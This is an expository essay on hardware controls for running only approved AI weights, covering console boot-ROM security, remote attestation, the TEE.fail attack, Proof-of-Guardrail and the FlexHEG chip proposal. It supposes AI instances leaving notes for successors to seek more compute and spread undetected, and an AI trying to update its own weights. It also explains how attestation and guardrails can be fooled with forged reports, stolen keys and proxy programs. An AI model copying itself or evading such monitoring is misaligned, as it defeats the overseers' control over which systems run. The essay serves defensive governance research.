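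Companies keep putting boot ROM code where they cannot repair it, a practice Temkin defended in remarks quoted by Kotaku Australia. If Nintendo could patch the boot ROM of a console it had already sold, a hacker with a strong enough attack could patch it too, and every later check would depend on the hacker's code. A permanent boot ROM prevents this, but it also preserves any mistake for the life of the chip. The factory can correct chips it has not yet shipped, but not those already in use.

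A maker could allow repairs to the first code if they carried a valid signature. The permanent part would then be the small program that checks the repairs, and a mistake there would be just as lasting. Theft of the signing key would also do more harm, since the thief could rewrite the first code itself. This trade-off seems impossible to avoid entirely, so it is probably best to keep the permanent part very small and test it heavily. For AI hardware, one would also want a plan for finding and replacing every flawed chip, because selling improved hardware the next year, as console makers mostly do, would leave the old machines running.

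### Xbox One and PlayStation 5 in late 2026

Microsoft took a similar approach with the Xbox One. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes separate protection for the operating system, the hypervisor and the other layers, with keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next. Microsoft could replace any broken layer except the boot ROM, so it kept the boot ROM tiny, built in defenses against electrical interference, and added random pauses to make that interference hard to time.

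In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both lasted close to six years without this happening. He was probably wrong about the PlayStation 4, because Kotaku says people considered it jailbroken, or freed from its maker's restrictions, by 2016. The Xbox One lasted more than twelve years.

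In early 2026 Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, showed how to break the Xbox One's security. Two precisely timed drops in the supply voltage made the chip skip a protective step and then run the attacker's code. The attack targets the boot ROM, which every later check depends on, so it gives control of all the software and access to the encrypted games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw in existing consoles, but the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later One S and One X. In *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018) had already listed protection against such electrical attacks as a feature of the One X.

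This is close to a complete success for Microsoft, which had been selling a newer generation of consoles for over five years by the time the first Xbox One was hacked. A lock on AI hardware would need to last as long as the chips could run a dangerous AI. That might be longer than their commercial life, because more efficient software lets old chips do more.

Hackers have repeatedly broken the PlayStation 5's system software, which Sony can replace. In late September 2026 they released Relapse, a jailbreak that works on almost every version, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). On October 20, SecurityDog's *PS5 Firmware 14.10 zeigt Debug Settings, was heißt das für GTA 6?* (2026) reported that the public methods work only up to version 13.60. The same day, a developer called Gezine posted a short video that appeared to show version 14.10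 being broken, but kept the method private. Gezine thought that copying games from the new version would probably also require a flaw in the hypervisor.

Within days, Sony had paid $50,000 for a PS5 hypervisor flaw that a hacker had found with the help of AI. CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026) reports that this angered hobbyists who had hoped to use such a flaw to run Linux, because Sony can fix flaws it knows about. The permanent part of the console may also be weaker now, because somebody allegedly leaked its boot ROM keys at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that Sony cannot change these keys in consoles it has sold. The keys do not unlock a console by themselves, but they would let hackers decrypt the bootloader and study it for mistakes.

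As of late 2026, no public jailbreak works on a fully updated PlayStation 5, but owners of vulnerable consoles can keep them vulnerable by refusing updates. Many update anyway because new games require it. Enforcing copy authority could not rely on that incentive if an operator already has the altered AI they want.

### Would guards have helped?

Consoles may be an unfair comparison for data centers, because console owners could experiment in private for years, ruin a few machines and buy more, while a data center has locked doors, cameras and staff. Weston quotes an old Microsoft rule of thumb that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it isn't your computer anymore. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, also criticize research on protecting circuit boards for often citing console modifications as a motive while rarely discussing implementation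 errors or the design of the whole system.

The objection holds for the Xbox One. Gaasedelen's attack required modified hardware and patient experiments, which an outsider could hardly manage unnoticed in a guarded building. Guards would also have made the Switch and iPhone attacks much harder, since these need a cable and access to the device. But guards would not have protected Sony's signing key, which anyone could calculate at home from two signatures, and they do not stop software attacks, such as several of those on the PlayStation 5.

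Guards can keep thieves away from the machines, but guards who work for the data center's operator can't be relied on to stop the operator from running an unauthorized copy. An operator who wants to do so is in the same position as the console owner, with far more money. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than $600 and accepted that a well-equipped laboratory could still succeed. A single AI server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so paying for such a laboratory could be worthwhile, and researchers have already mounted physical attacks on server chips. Guards would therefore have to answer to someone other than the operator, and inspectors would need to check the machines. This is at least feasible for a few large data centers, though it would be impossible for consoles in 15 million homes.

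### Whose machine is it?

People were already arguing in the early 2000s about whether hardware should enforce rules against its owner. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group, and Microsoft's Palladium project both planned to bring hardware roots of trust and remote attestation to ordinary PCs. Slides about the first Xbox, from the 2002 cryptographic hardware conference CHES, called the console a trusted PC "comparable in spirit" to both. The things they aimed to prevent included copying games, cheating, and turning the subsidized console into an ordinary computer that runs Linux. Installing Linux mainly hurts Microsoft's business, whereas cheating spoils the game for other players.

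Supporters of trusted computing said it would let a bank or an employer check that a remote computer was free of malicious software. Critics, including the security researcher Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, replied that companies could use the same check to shut out competitors' programs or control what people did with their own files. Sony later provided a fairly clear example when it removed the ability to run Linux from PlayStation 3 consoles sold with that feature.

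In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested a compromise called "owner override." It would let someone physically present at a computer make it report that it was running any software they chose. Attestation would still expose a virus, but nobody could use it to control the owner. This is attractive for PCs, but it would defeat copy authority, because an operator running an altered AI could make the computer report that it was running the master weights.

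Copy authority thus requires the same power that the critics opposed. The case for it is stronger than Sony's or Microsoft's, since an altered AI might copy itself, which a pirated game does not do. But if the key holder withdrew a good AI or signed a bad one, owners who cannot override the check would have no way to refuse.

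## Remote attestation on AI chips, and the TEE.fail attack

Remote attestation gives a developer some control over a machine that someone else owns. The developer sends its weights to the operator's server in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only after checking a signed report of the software the server is running. An operator who refuses the check gets no usable weights. Cloud companies already sell this service for AI as "confidential computing".

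The first trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and could run only programs written for them. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has extended the protection to GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it covers the weights, the prompts and the generated text, in the GPU's memory and on the links between chips.

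### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The developer first sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before, which the server must include in its report. Otherwise the operator could start the approved software once, save the report, and resend it after switching to different software.

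By then the server has measured its software. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents, and programs that start later add their own hashes. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a standard format for the results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). The format includes the version of Intel's security firmware and whether two settings were on: secure boot, and a debugging mode that lets the operator read the protected memory.

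The GPU produces a separate report. According to a user's question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver passes the request to a small processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.

Next, a program inside the virtual machine generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. Intel's reports have room for 64 bytes of the program's own data, which is enough for a hash of the nonce and the new public key. The processor signs this hash together with the measurements:

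$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(n \,\|\, pk), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{chip}},\; m \,\|\, d),$$

where $n$ is the nonce, $pk$ the new public key, $m$ the measurements and $sk_{\text{chip}}$ a signing key held in the hardware. This simplifies Intel's scheme slightly. There, a permanent key that Intel has certified signs another key, and that other key signs the reports.

The developer, or a verification service working for it, then makes four checks:

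1. A chain of certificates leads from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root key, and the manufacturer has revoked none of them.
2. The signature $\sigma$ is valid.
3. The measurements $m$ match the expected values for approved firmware and software.
4. Hashing the nonce and the public key again gives $d$.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists similar checks for the GPU, including whether a response about revoked certificates is a replay of an old one. When a customer wants both chips checked together, Intel verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA.

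If every check passes, the developer encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with $pk$ and sends it to the server. The matching private key exists only inside the virtual machine that the report describes, so the operator cannot decrypt the message. Kostal and colleagues expect developers to release the key only if the processor, the virtual machine and every GPU have passed and belong together.

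The attestation report describes the software that will load the weights, but it doesn't yet cover the weights themselves. For copy authority, the approved software would have to apply the loading rule to them. Even then, the operator could later shut down the virtual machine and run an unsigned model on the same server without needing a key from anyone. Preventing that would require a chip that blocks unapproved work on its own, as in the FlexHEG proposal.

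### What each party takes on trust

The developer relies on Intel and NVIDIA to have built the chips honestly and kept their root keys secret. It also relies on whoever publishes the expected measurements, because a measurement is only a hash and is useless without knowing which software produces it. If the developer uses NVIDIA's verification service, it relies on that too. NVIDIA runs the service inside an attested environment, so a customer could ask for a report on the verifier, but that report would presumably also depend on NVIDIA's keys and reference values.

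*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs, concludes that customers of the three largest cloud providers all have to trust the provider. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines start from, but not the source code, so customers can confirm which firmware is running without knowing what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software, which then measures the customer's system. Amazon Web Services (AWS) signs the attestation reports for its Nitro Enclaves itself.

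The operator also takes a risk, because it runs a virtual machine whose contents it cannot inspect. A user who chats with the model usually has the least information and relies on someone else to have done the checks properly.

### Attestable Audits

A company can publish a good safety score for one model and then serve customers a different one. It may also be unwilling to show its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that the company cannot train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to address both problems.

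The company and the auditor each check a fresh TEE's attestation, then send it their encrypted files. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the score. Later, when a user connects, another TEE loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the record, and stops if they differ. This is very close to the loading rule for master weights, but a remote user can also confirm that the software applied the rule.

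The system also helps with quantized models, which an ordinary signature check rejects. A TEE can quantize the original weights with a known program and sign a statement that the new file, identified by its hash, was made from the original, identified by its own. A holder of copy authority could then accept smaller versions without reviewing each file from scratch, though it would still need to decide whether the conversion program was harmless.

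Schnabl and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. The following figures are theirs:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The reported cost of using the enclave is 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares the GPU with a processor that has no enclave. According to the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. The model also ran at higher precision on the GPU, where it answered 58.9% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 51.4% in the enclave.

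Most of this gap comes from running without a GPU, so it is a poor guide to how much attestation slows current AI servers. The team expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. That may be pessimistic, since *πCreds* (2026) states that many language models run with minimal slowdown in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not work together on one large model, but the newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs. Overhead is therefore unlikely to be what prevents developers from using attestation.

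### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to support a narrower claim. A developer who runs an AI agent as an online service may say that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's actions or answers, checks everything the agent does, but users cannot see whether this is true. The team therefore puts a public guardrail inside a TEE, with a wrapper program that all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The TEE measures the guardrail and the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, which stays private. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

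In simulated attacks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report, or the agent's answer, and verification failed every time, as intended. Running the system in the enclave made the guardrail and the answers 25% to 38% slower (34% on average, according to the paper). Producing a report took another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest one that could run the agent without an enclave (about a cent an hour), because the enclave has to hold an entire operating system in memory.

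The researchers warn that a valid report does not mean the answer is safe, because guardrails make mistakes. The one they tested for harmful content caught only 54% of unsafe examples. Its code is public, so a malicious developer can test against it in private until something gets through. The agent, which nobody has measured, might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail. The language model behind the agent, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers. The report could show which service the program called, but users had to decide whether to trust that service.

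This last limitation is the most serious for copy authority. An operator could obtain a valid report for a small approved program that sends every question to an altered AI elsewhere. Whoever checks the report would have to read the program closely enough to notice.

Both prototypes depend on AWS to measure the software correctly and protect the signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues write that memory encryption keeps out physical attackers, but the Ritual review says that Nitro lacks the kind of hardware memory encryption that Intel and AMD use, and that it offers no protection against an AWS insider with access to the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that even Intel's and AMD's encryption gives little protection against someone who can open the server.

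### What TEE.fail broke

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company, disclosed the attack in October 2025. The team placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard to observe the encrypted data going past. Similar attacks had worked on an older type of memory a few weeks before, but this was the first on DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team spent less than $1,000, mostly on secondhand parts, and says that hobbyists could do the same.

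| Technology | What the researchers achieved | Guarantee that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Extracted the key that certifies a machine's reports | A valid report comes from a real TEE |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine | The operator cannot learn what is in protected memory |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Passed off a report from another computer's GPU as their own | The GPU in the report is the one doing the work |

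The Intel machines were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. AMD's newest chips have a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it does not protect against a device attached to the memory. In one demonstration, the researchers ran a language model's chat service without TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation. An operator could use the same method to serve an altered AI while customers received attestations that the approved one was running in a protected machine.

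The attack has two underlying causes. One is that the memory encryption repeats itself. A server chip encrypts data using a secret key $K$ and the data's address $a$ in memory:

$$C = E_K(a, P),$$

where $P$ is the original data and $C$ the encrypted version. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same $C$ appears both times. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see that a value has come back, and patterns of this kind can give away a secret. The remedy is to add a number that changes with every write, so that repeated data looks different each time.

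Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers did this. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped it on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. This made sense for customers who wanted to run large programs, and no large AI would fit otherwise. But the TEEs big enough for AI are therefore weaker against physical attack than the small ones they replaced.

The other cause is that NVIDIA's report was not tied to a particular server. It shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. Normally, approved software in the virtual machine collects the report from the GPU in the same server, and the processor's report is the evidence that the approved software is running. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could supply a GPU report from anywhere without needing NVIDIA's key.

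### "Out of scope"

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the attack was disclosed, lists three generations of Xeon server processors as affected. It repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel never promised to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel told the researchers that an update could not repair the encryption in existing chips.

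The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Many customers evidently agreed. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passed attestation, wherever it was, because the networks were meant to work without trusting the operators.

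The manufacturers have a fair case where the customer trusts the data center and mainly fears hackers or other tenants. The Ritual review points out that a stranger would have to get past Google's armed guards and biometric locks to attach a device to a server. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google and argues that removing the operator from the list of trusted parties was always a bad goal. In Glaze's view, confidential computing is useful because it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive.

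That defense does not cover copy authority, because the operator may itself want to run unauthorized copies. If so, the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the guarantee.

### Why a leaked key is worse than a hacked machine

The damage from a leaked attestation key isn't limited to what one server holds, as it is at first in an ordinary break-in, and the owner can't stop it by disconnecting that server. The verifier receives only a set of measurements and a signature, and the signature is valid no matter who used the key to make it. Anyone with the key can fill in the approved measurements, sign them on an ordinary computer with no TEE, and receive the decryption key for the weights. According to the Ritual review, the researchers forged a report with nonsense measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. *πCreds* concludes that extracting such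 a key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees."

An attacker could also use one stolen key to forge reports from any number of machines that don't exist. The certificate identifies the server the key came from, so a verifier might become suspicious if the same server seemed to be in a hundred places. But a careful attacker could avoid suspicion, since one successful report is enough to get the weights.

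An attacker can also steal the attestation key before the current owner receives the machine. In November 2025, a user named Elod asked on Intel's support forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, what to do about processors bought secondhand, since a previous owner could have extracted the key months or years earlier. Locking the server in a guarded room after delivery would not help. Some attacks don't require physical access at all. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret behind an older AMD chip's attestation key.

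Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a procedure for restoring trust after a flaw. Intel issues updated components, and customers then use attestation to confirm that a machine has installed them. This works when the flaw is in something Intel can update, but the memory encryption engine is part of the chip.

Adding more machines makes the problem worse. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines all share one master key, and getting it out of a single machine was enough to read everyone's data. A developer that sends its weights to $N$ servers is in a similar position. If each server independently has a probability $p$ of leaking them, the probability of at least one leak is

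$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and 1,000 servers, this is 63%. Adding operators helps with checking answers, because one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result when several run the same computation, as the Ritual review explains. Schnabl and colleagues found the same trade-off when they considered running an audit on several makers' TEEs at once. The result would be harder to fake, but a single broken TEE could leak the model. Keeping weights away from unapproved machines requires secrecy, so a developer should want few servers and know where they are.

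### Changes by late 2026

*TEE Anchor* (September 2026) says that the encryption needs a new design inside the processor and that waiting for one is "not realistic as of 2026." It proposes that organizations endorse the machines they run, so that a verifier can rely on more than the chip's own key.

Most of the changes have been of this kind. After the attack, blockchain networks began to admit only approved operators or machines in known places. The Ritual review found that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestation does not show where a machine is, and proposes tying each report to a known data center. An alliance of companies with the same name sends people to confirm that a given provider holds particular processors. This is slow because someone has to verify each processor, but a forged report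 alone would not get an unlisted machine accepted.

Intel prefers a signed statement from the machine's owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that attestation alone cannot show whether the expected cloud company operates a machine. In their July draft, the owner or its representative signs a statement that a processor with a given identity number belongs to a named company. A verifier then looks for the same number in the attestation report. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements.

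Intel's tool makes the statements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods, and nobody can revoke an individual statement. If a company sells a server in the second year, the old statement still lists the company as the owner unless somebody resets the processor's identity. A more basic problem is that whoever controls the machine may want to run unauthorized copies, and the statement only shows who that is. It would still give inspectors a list of machines and somebody to hold responsible.

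Work on the GPU problem is also unfinished. The format by Kostal and colleagues has an optional field for whether all the parts of a server are provably bound together, and "unknown" is a permitted value. A verifier that accepted a report without this field could make the same mistake that TEE.fail exploited. In July 2026 the engineers issued another draft, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), which keeps the aim of binding all the parts before anyone releases a secret.

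### The same weights, behaving differently

Suppose that nobody has stolen a key and the report is genuine. It is still only a snapshot, so Kostal and colleagues require operators to block later changes such as plugging in another GPU. An AI's behavior can change after that moment without any change to the file of weights. One can write its output as

$$y = F(W, \Delta, c, s),$$

where $W$ is the approved weights, $\Delta$ any added weights, $c$ the context (everything in the current input, including hidden instructions), $s$ the memory stored from earlier sessions, and $F$ the software and firmware that do the computation. Condition 5 requires that what runs stays what the key signed. A hash of $W$ fixes only one of the five things that determine the answer.

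| What can change | Does a report at start-up cover it? | How a system could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured firmware and software ($F$) | Yes | Compare with expected values and repeat the check after changes |
| Weights ($W$) | Only if the measured software hashes them | Put the hash in the report, as Attestable Audits does |
| Added modules ($\Delta$) | Only if the measured software hashes them too | Record every module as it loads |
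| Context ($c$) | No | Sign a hash of the input with each answer |
| Stored memory ($s$) | No | Erase it, or hash it before each use |

Added modules are the easiest of these to overlook. If a network has one approved weight, 2, and a module adds −3, the network behaves as though the weight were −1, but the original file keeps its approved hash. Intel's TDX has registers that can record such additions while the machine runs. When a module loads, the software replaces the register's value $r$ with $\mathrm{Hash}(r \,\|\, h)$, where $h$ is the module's hash. Later additions cannot erase an earlier one, so a report made in the evening would still reflect a module loaded at noon. But the software has to make each entry, so the verifier needs to know that the approved software always does.

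An attestation report covers only the items on its list of measurements, of which firmware appears to be the best covered. The Ritual review describes configuration tables that a cloud server passes to a virtual machine at start-up, which can contain code with access to protected memory. Google did not publish signed reference values for these tables, so a customer could confirm the firmware and still miss a change in them. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the security company and NVIDIA demonstrated in October 2026 that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

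Context is harder because it changes with every question. Both systems described above can sign a hash of the user's question along with the answer, which proves what the user asked. But Proof-of-Guardrail leaves out the developer's hidden instructions because they are part of the private agent, so its report would not show an instruction to favor one company's products. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a TEE can also prove which website a program took its data from, but not that the data is correct.

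Stored memory matters most for a population of AIs, because it can pass from one instance to the next. An instance might write a note advising its successors to request more computing power and to keep the note. Every instance that followed the note would behave differently from the approved AI, even though its weights were identical to the master weights. If such notes helped instances multiply, they could spread as altered weights would, and checking the weights' signature would not detect them.

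Schnabl and colleagues avoid this by giving each user session a new virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage. As in the germline arrangement, nothing an instance learns is kept after the session ends. That works for answering test questions, but an AI that manages a construction project for two years needs its notes from the first year. A hash can show that nobody has altered those notes since the AI wrote them, but somebody still has to read them to find out whether they are safe to pass on.

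## The FlexHEG proposal: chips that would refuse forbidden workloads

With remote attestation, a developer can withhold its weights from a machine that fails the check, but the machine's operator can still run any other AI on it. To stop that, the chip itself would have to block unapproved work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a chip, called FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it. The reports are mainly meant to help rival states keep agreements about AI, such as a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, but the same hardware could enforce a rule about which weights may run.

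### A second processor in a sealed box

A FlexHEG device contains an ordinary AI chip, such as a GPU, and a much smaller guarantee processor that monitors the chip and can block its work. A secure enclosure surrounds both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes making the guarantee processor's design public so that outsiders can audit it. Few chipmakers would publish the design of a leading GPU, which is a good reason to keep the guarantee processor separate from the AI chip.

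Petrie and Aarne favor an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the GPU. The guarantee processor can use the interlock to hold back anything that breaks a rule before it gets there, even if nobody trusts the GPU's internal design. Petrie and Aarne prefer this to having the processor read the GPU's memory or measure its power use, because an operator might feed it false readings.

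The quickest way to build an interlock may be to replace the network card that connects a server's GPUs to other servers. But an AI small enough for one server could load from that server's own disk without passing through the network card. The card would have to read the GPU's memory to detect the AI, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify such reads. For signed weights, an interlock built into the chip would be much better, though slower to develop.

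The enclosure has to keep the owner out. If inspectors visit regularly, an enclosure that shows visible marks after a break-in may be enough. Otherwise the device must disable itself before an intruder can reach the keys. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and cutting it changes its electrical resistance. When the device detects this change, it erases its keys and destroys the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner unplugs the machine. Since the GPU's memory would be inside too, the owner could not attach a device to it as the TEE.fail researchers did.

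Such enclosures already protect small security processors, but a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling has to pass through the enclosure wall without giving attackers a way in. Petrie and Aarne found no publicly known case of anyone defeating an enclosure with the highest current US security rating, but they think a state could probably defeat the best ones available.

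Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, although early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. If the parts can easily be added to existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment could take two to four years. If manufacturers have to build the parts into new chips, the estimate is one to four years for new designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier AI development. That transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034 if work started in January 2027. Ansari still classed FlexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), so the longer estimate seems safer for planning.

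### Running only signed weights

The FlexHEG proposal already includes a limited form of the rule. Authorities could sign a particular model as safe, and FlexHEG chips would run it even when they were not allowed to run anything else. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips used to run AI, rather than develop it, might always work this way. A holder of copy authority would make every chip work this way permanently.

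Petrie and Aarne do not work out this rule in detail, but their components could enforce it roughly as follows:

1. The key holder signs the root of a hash tree over the weights, together with a compute graph, which lists the mathematical operations the AI performs and the data each one uses.
2. As the weights enter the chip, the interlock hashes them block by block and stops any block that does not match.
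3. While the AI runs, the guarantee processor logs the GPU's operations and compares them with the signed graph.
4. It also repeats a random sample of the operations, in case the GPU has done something other than what it reported.
5. If the weights leave the chip, the interlock encrypts them so that only another FlexHEG chip can read them.

The random sample can be small. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, which could repeat about one operation in 192. If the GPU misreports $n$ operations and cannot predict which ones the guarantee processor will repeat, the probability that all of them escape notice is

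$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{192}\right)^n.$$

For 1,000 false reports, this is about 0.5%. The check also continues while the AI runs, so it comes much closer to meeting condition 5 than an attestation report at start-up does. If an AI tried to update its own weights, it would depart from the signed graph, and the chip would stop it.

The rules and the list of approved models will eventually need to change. A FlexHEG chip would accept an update to either only if at least $k$ of $n$ named parties, such as five of seven governments, had signed it.

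### Limiting the number of copies

A signature is equally valid on every copy of a file, so this rule would allow any number of instances of the approved AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists "single-instance enforcement" as a hardware defense against covert large-scale deployment. Expiring licenses, fixed groups of chips and the locking of models to hardware could also provide a count of instances. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes all three among the technical means of enforcing a pause in AI development.

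#### Licenses that expire

A chip could require a signed license with an expiry date and stop working when the license runs out. The owner could block a shutdown command, but blocking a license renewal would only cause the chip to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider expiry the only reliable remote off switch. The chip needs no internet connection, since someone can bring the new license on a memory stick.

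Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features for paying customers in a similar way. Another proposal spreads 10,000 small license-checking circuits across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would add only 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of NVIDIA's H100.

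To count copies, the license could specify both the weights and the chip:

$$\text{run } W \text{ on chip } i \text{ at time } t \text{ only if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\; \mathrm{Hash}(W) \,\|\, i \,\|\, T,\; \sigma) \text{ succeeds and } t < T,$$

where $T$ is the expiry date and the other symbols are as before. A holder of copy authority that has issued 1,000 licenses then knows that at most 1,000 properly working chips can run the AI. Expiry also solves a problem with fuses on game consoles, since a machine kept offline would stop running withdrawn weights when its license ended. But with three-month licenses, an operator could ignore a withdrawal for up to three months. The 1% fallback would be a poor choice here, because an operator could use 100 unlicensed chips to do the work of one.

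#### Limits on connections

A large AI needs several chips working together. Under a proposal called Fixed Set, each chip could communicate at high speed only with a preauthorized group of chips. FlexHEG could enforce this with encryption. Each guarantee processor would generate a key for its outgoing data and send the key only to the approved chips, so no other chip could read the data.

If an AI needs eight chips and the key holder authorizes 8,000 chips in groups of eight, at most 1,000 copies can run at once. However, compressing the weights to half their size could double that number, and an altered AI the same size as the approved one would also fit on the chips.

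The limits people have suggested are also too loose for this purpose. Ansari mentions a proposal to restrict communication outside the group to less than 1 GB per second, which was meant to hinder training. Running an AI requires much less communication. If each chip holds some of the layers, it passes on only the output of its last layer, perhaps 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or 16 KB per token. A connection of 1 GB per second could carry the output for about 60,000 tokens per second. The limits may not hinder training for long either, because companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

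#### Weights that fail on other hardware

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues from Cambridge, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind tested ways of making a model work only on chosen chips (*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, 2024). They distinguish soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on other chips, from hard locks, which make it useless on them.

A soft lock relies on the fact that chips differ in the number formats and shortcuts they handle efficiently. The researchers fine-tuned models to minimize

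$$L(f_a(x), y) + \lambda\,\bigl(\epsilon - L(f_u(x), y)\bigr)^2,$$

where $L$ measures the error, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer, and $f_a$ and $f_u$ are the same model in the authorized and unauthorized configurations. The first term rewards correct answers in the authorized configuration. The second pushes the error in the other configuration toward a high target, $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. The team's 2025 poster, also by Clifford and colleagues, includes these results for image-recognition models:

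| What the lock depends on | Accuracy, authorized | Accuracy, unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights set to zero | 93% | 10% |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit integers | 90% | 28% |
| 8-bit integers instead of 8-bit floating-point numbers | 47% | 41% |

The first lock worked almost perfectly, since random guessing among the ten categories would also be right 10% of the time. The last one failed because it ruined the model even in the authorized configuration. An attacker can also make an unauthorized chip imitate the authorized configuration. In the team's tests, this made the work 1.9 to 3.5 times slower. That would be inconvenient for a business but probably wouldn't stop someone determined to run a copy.

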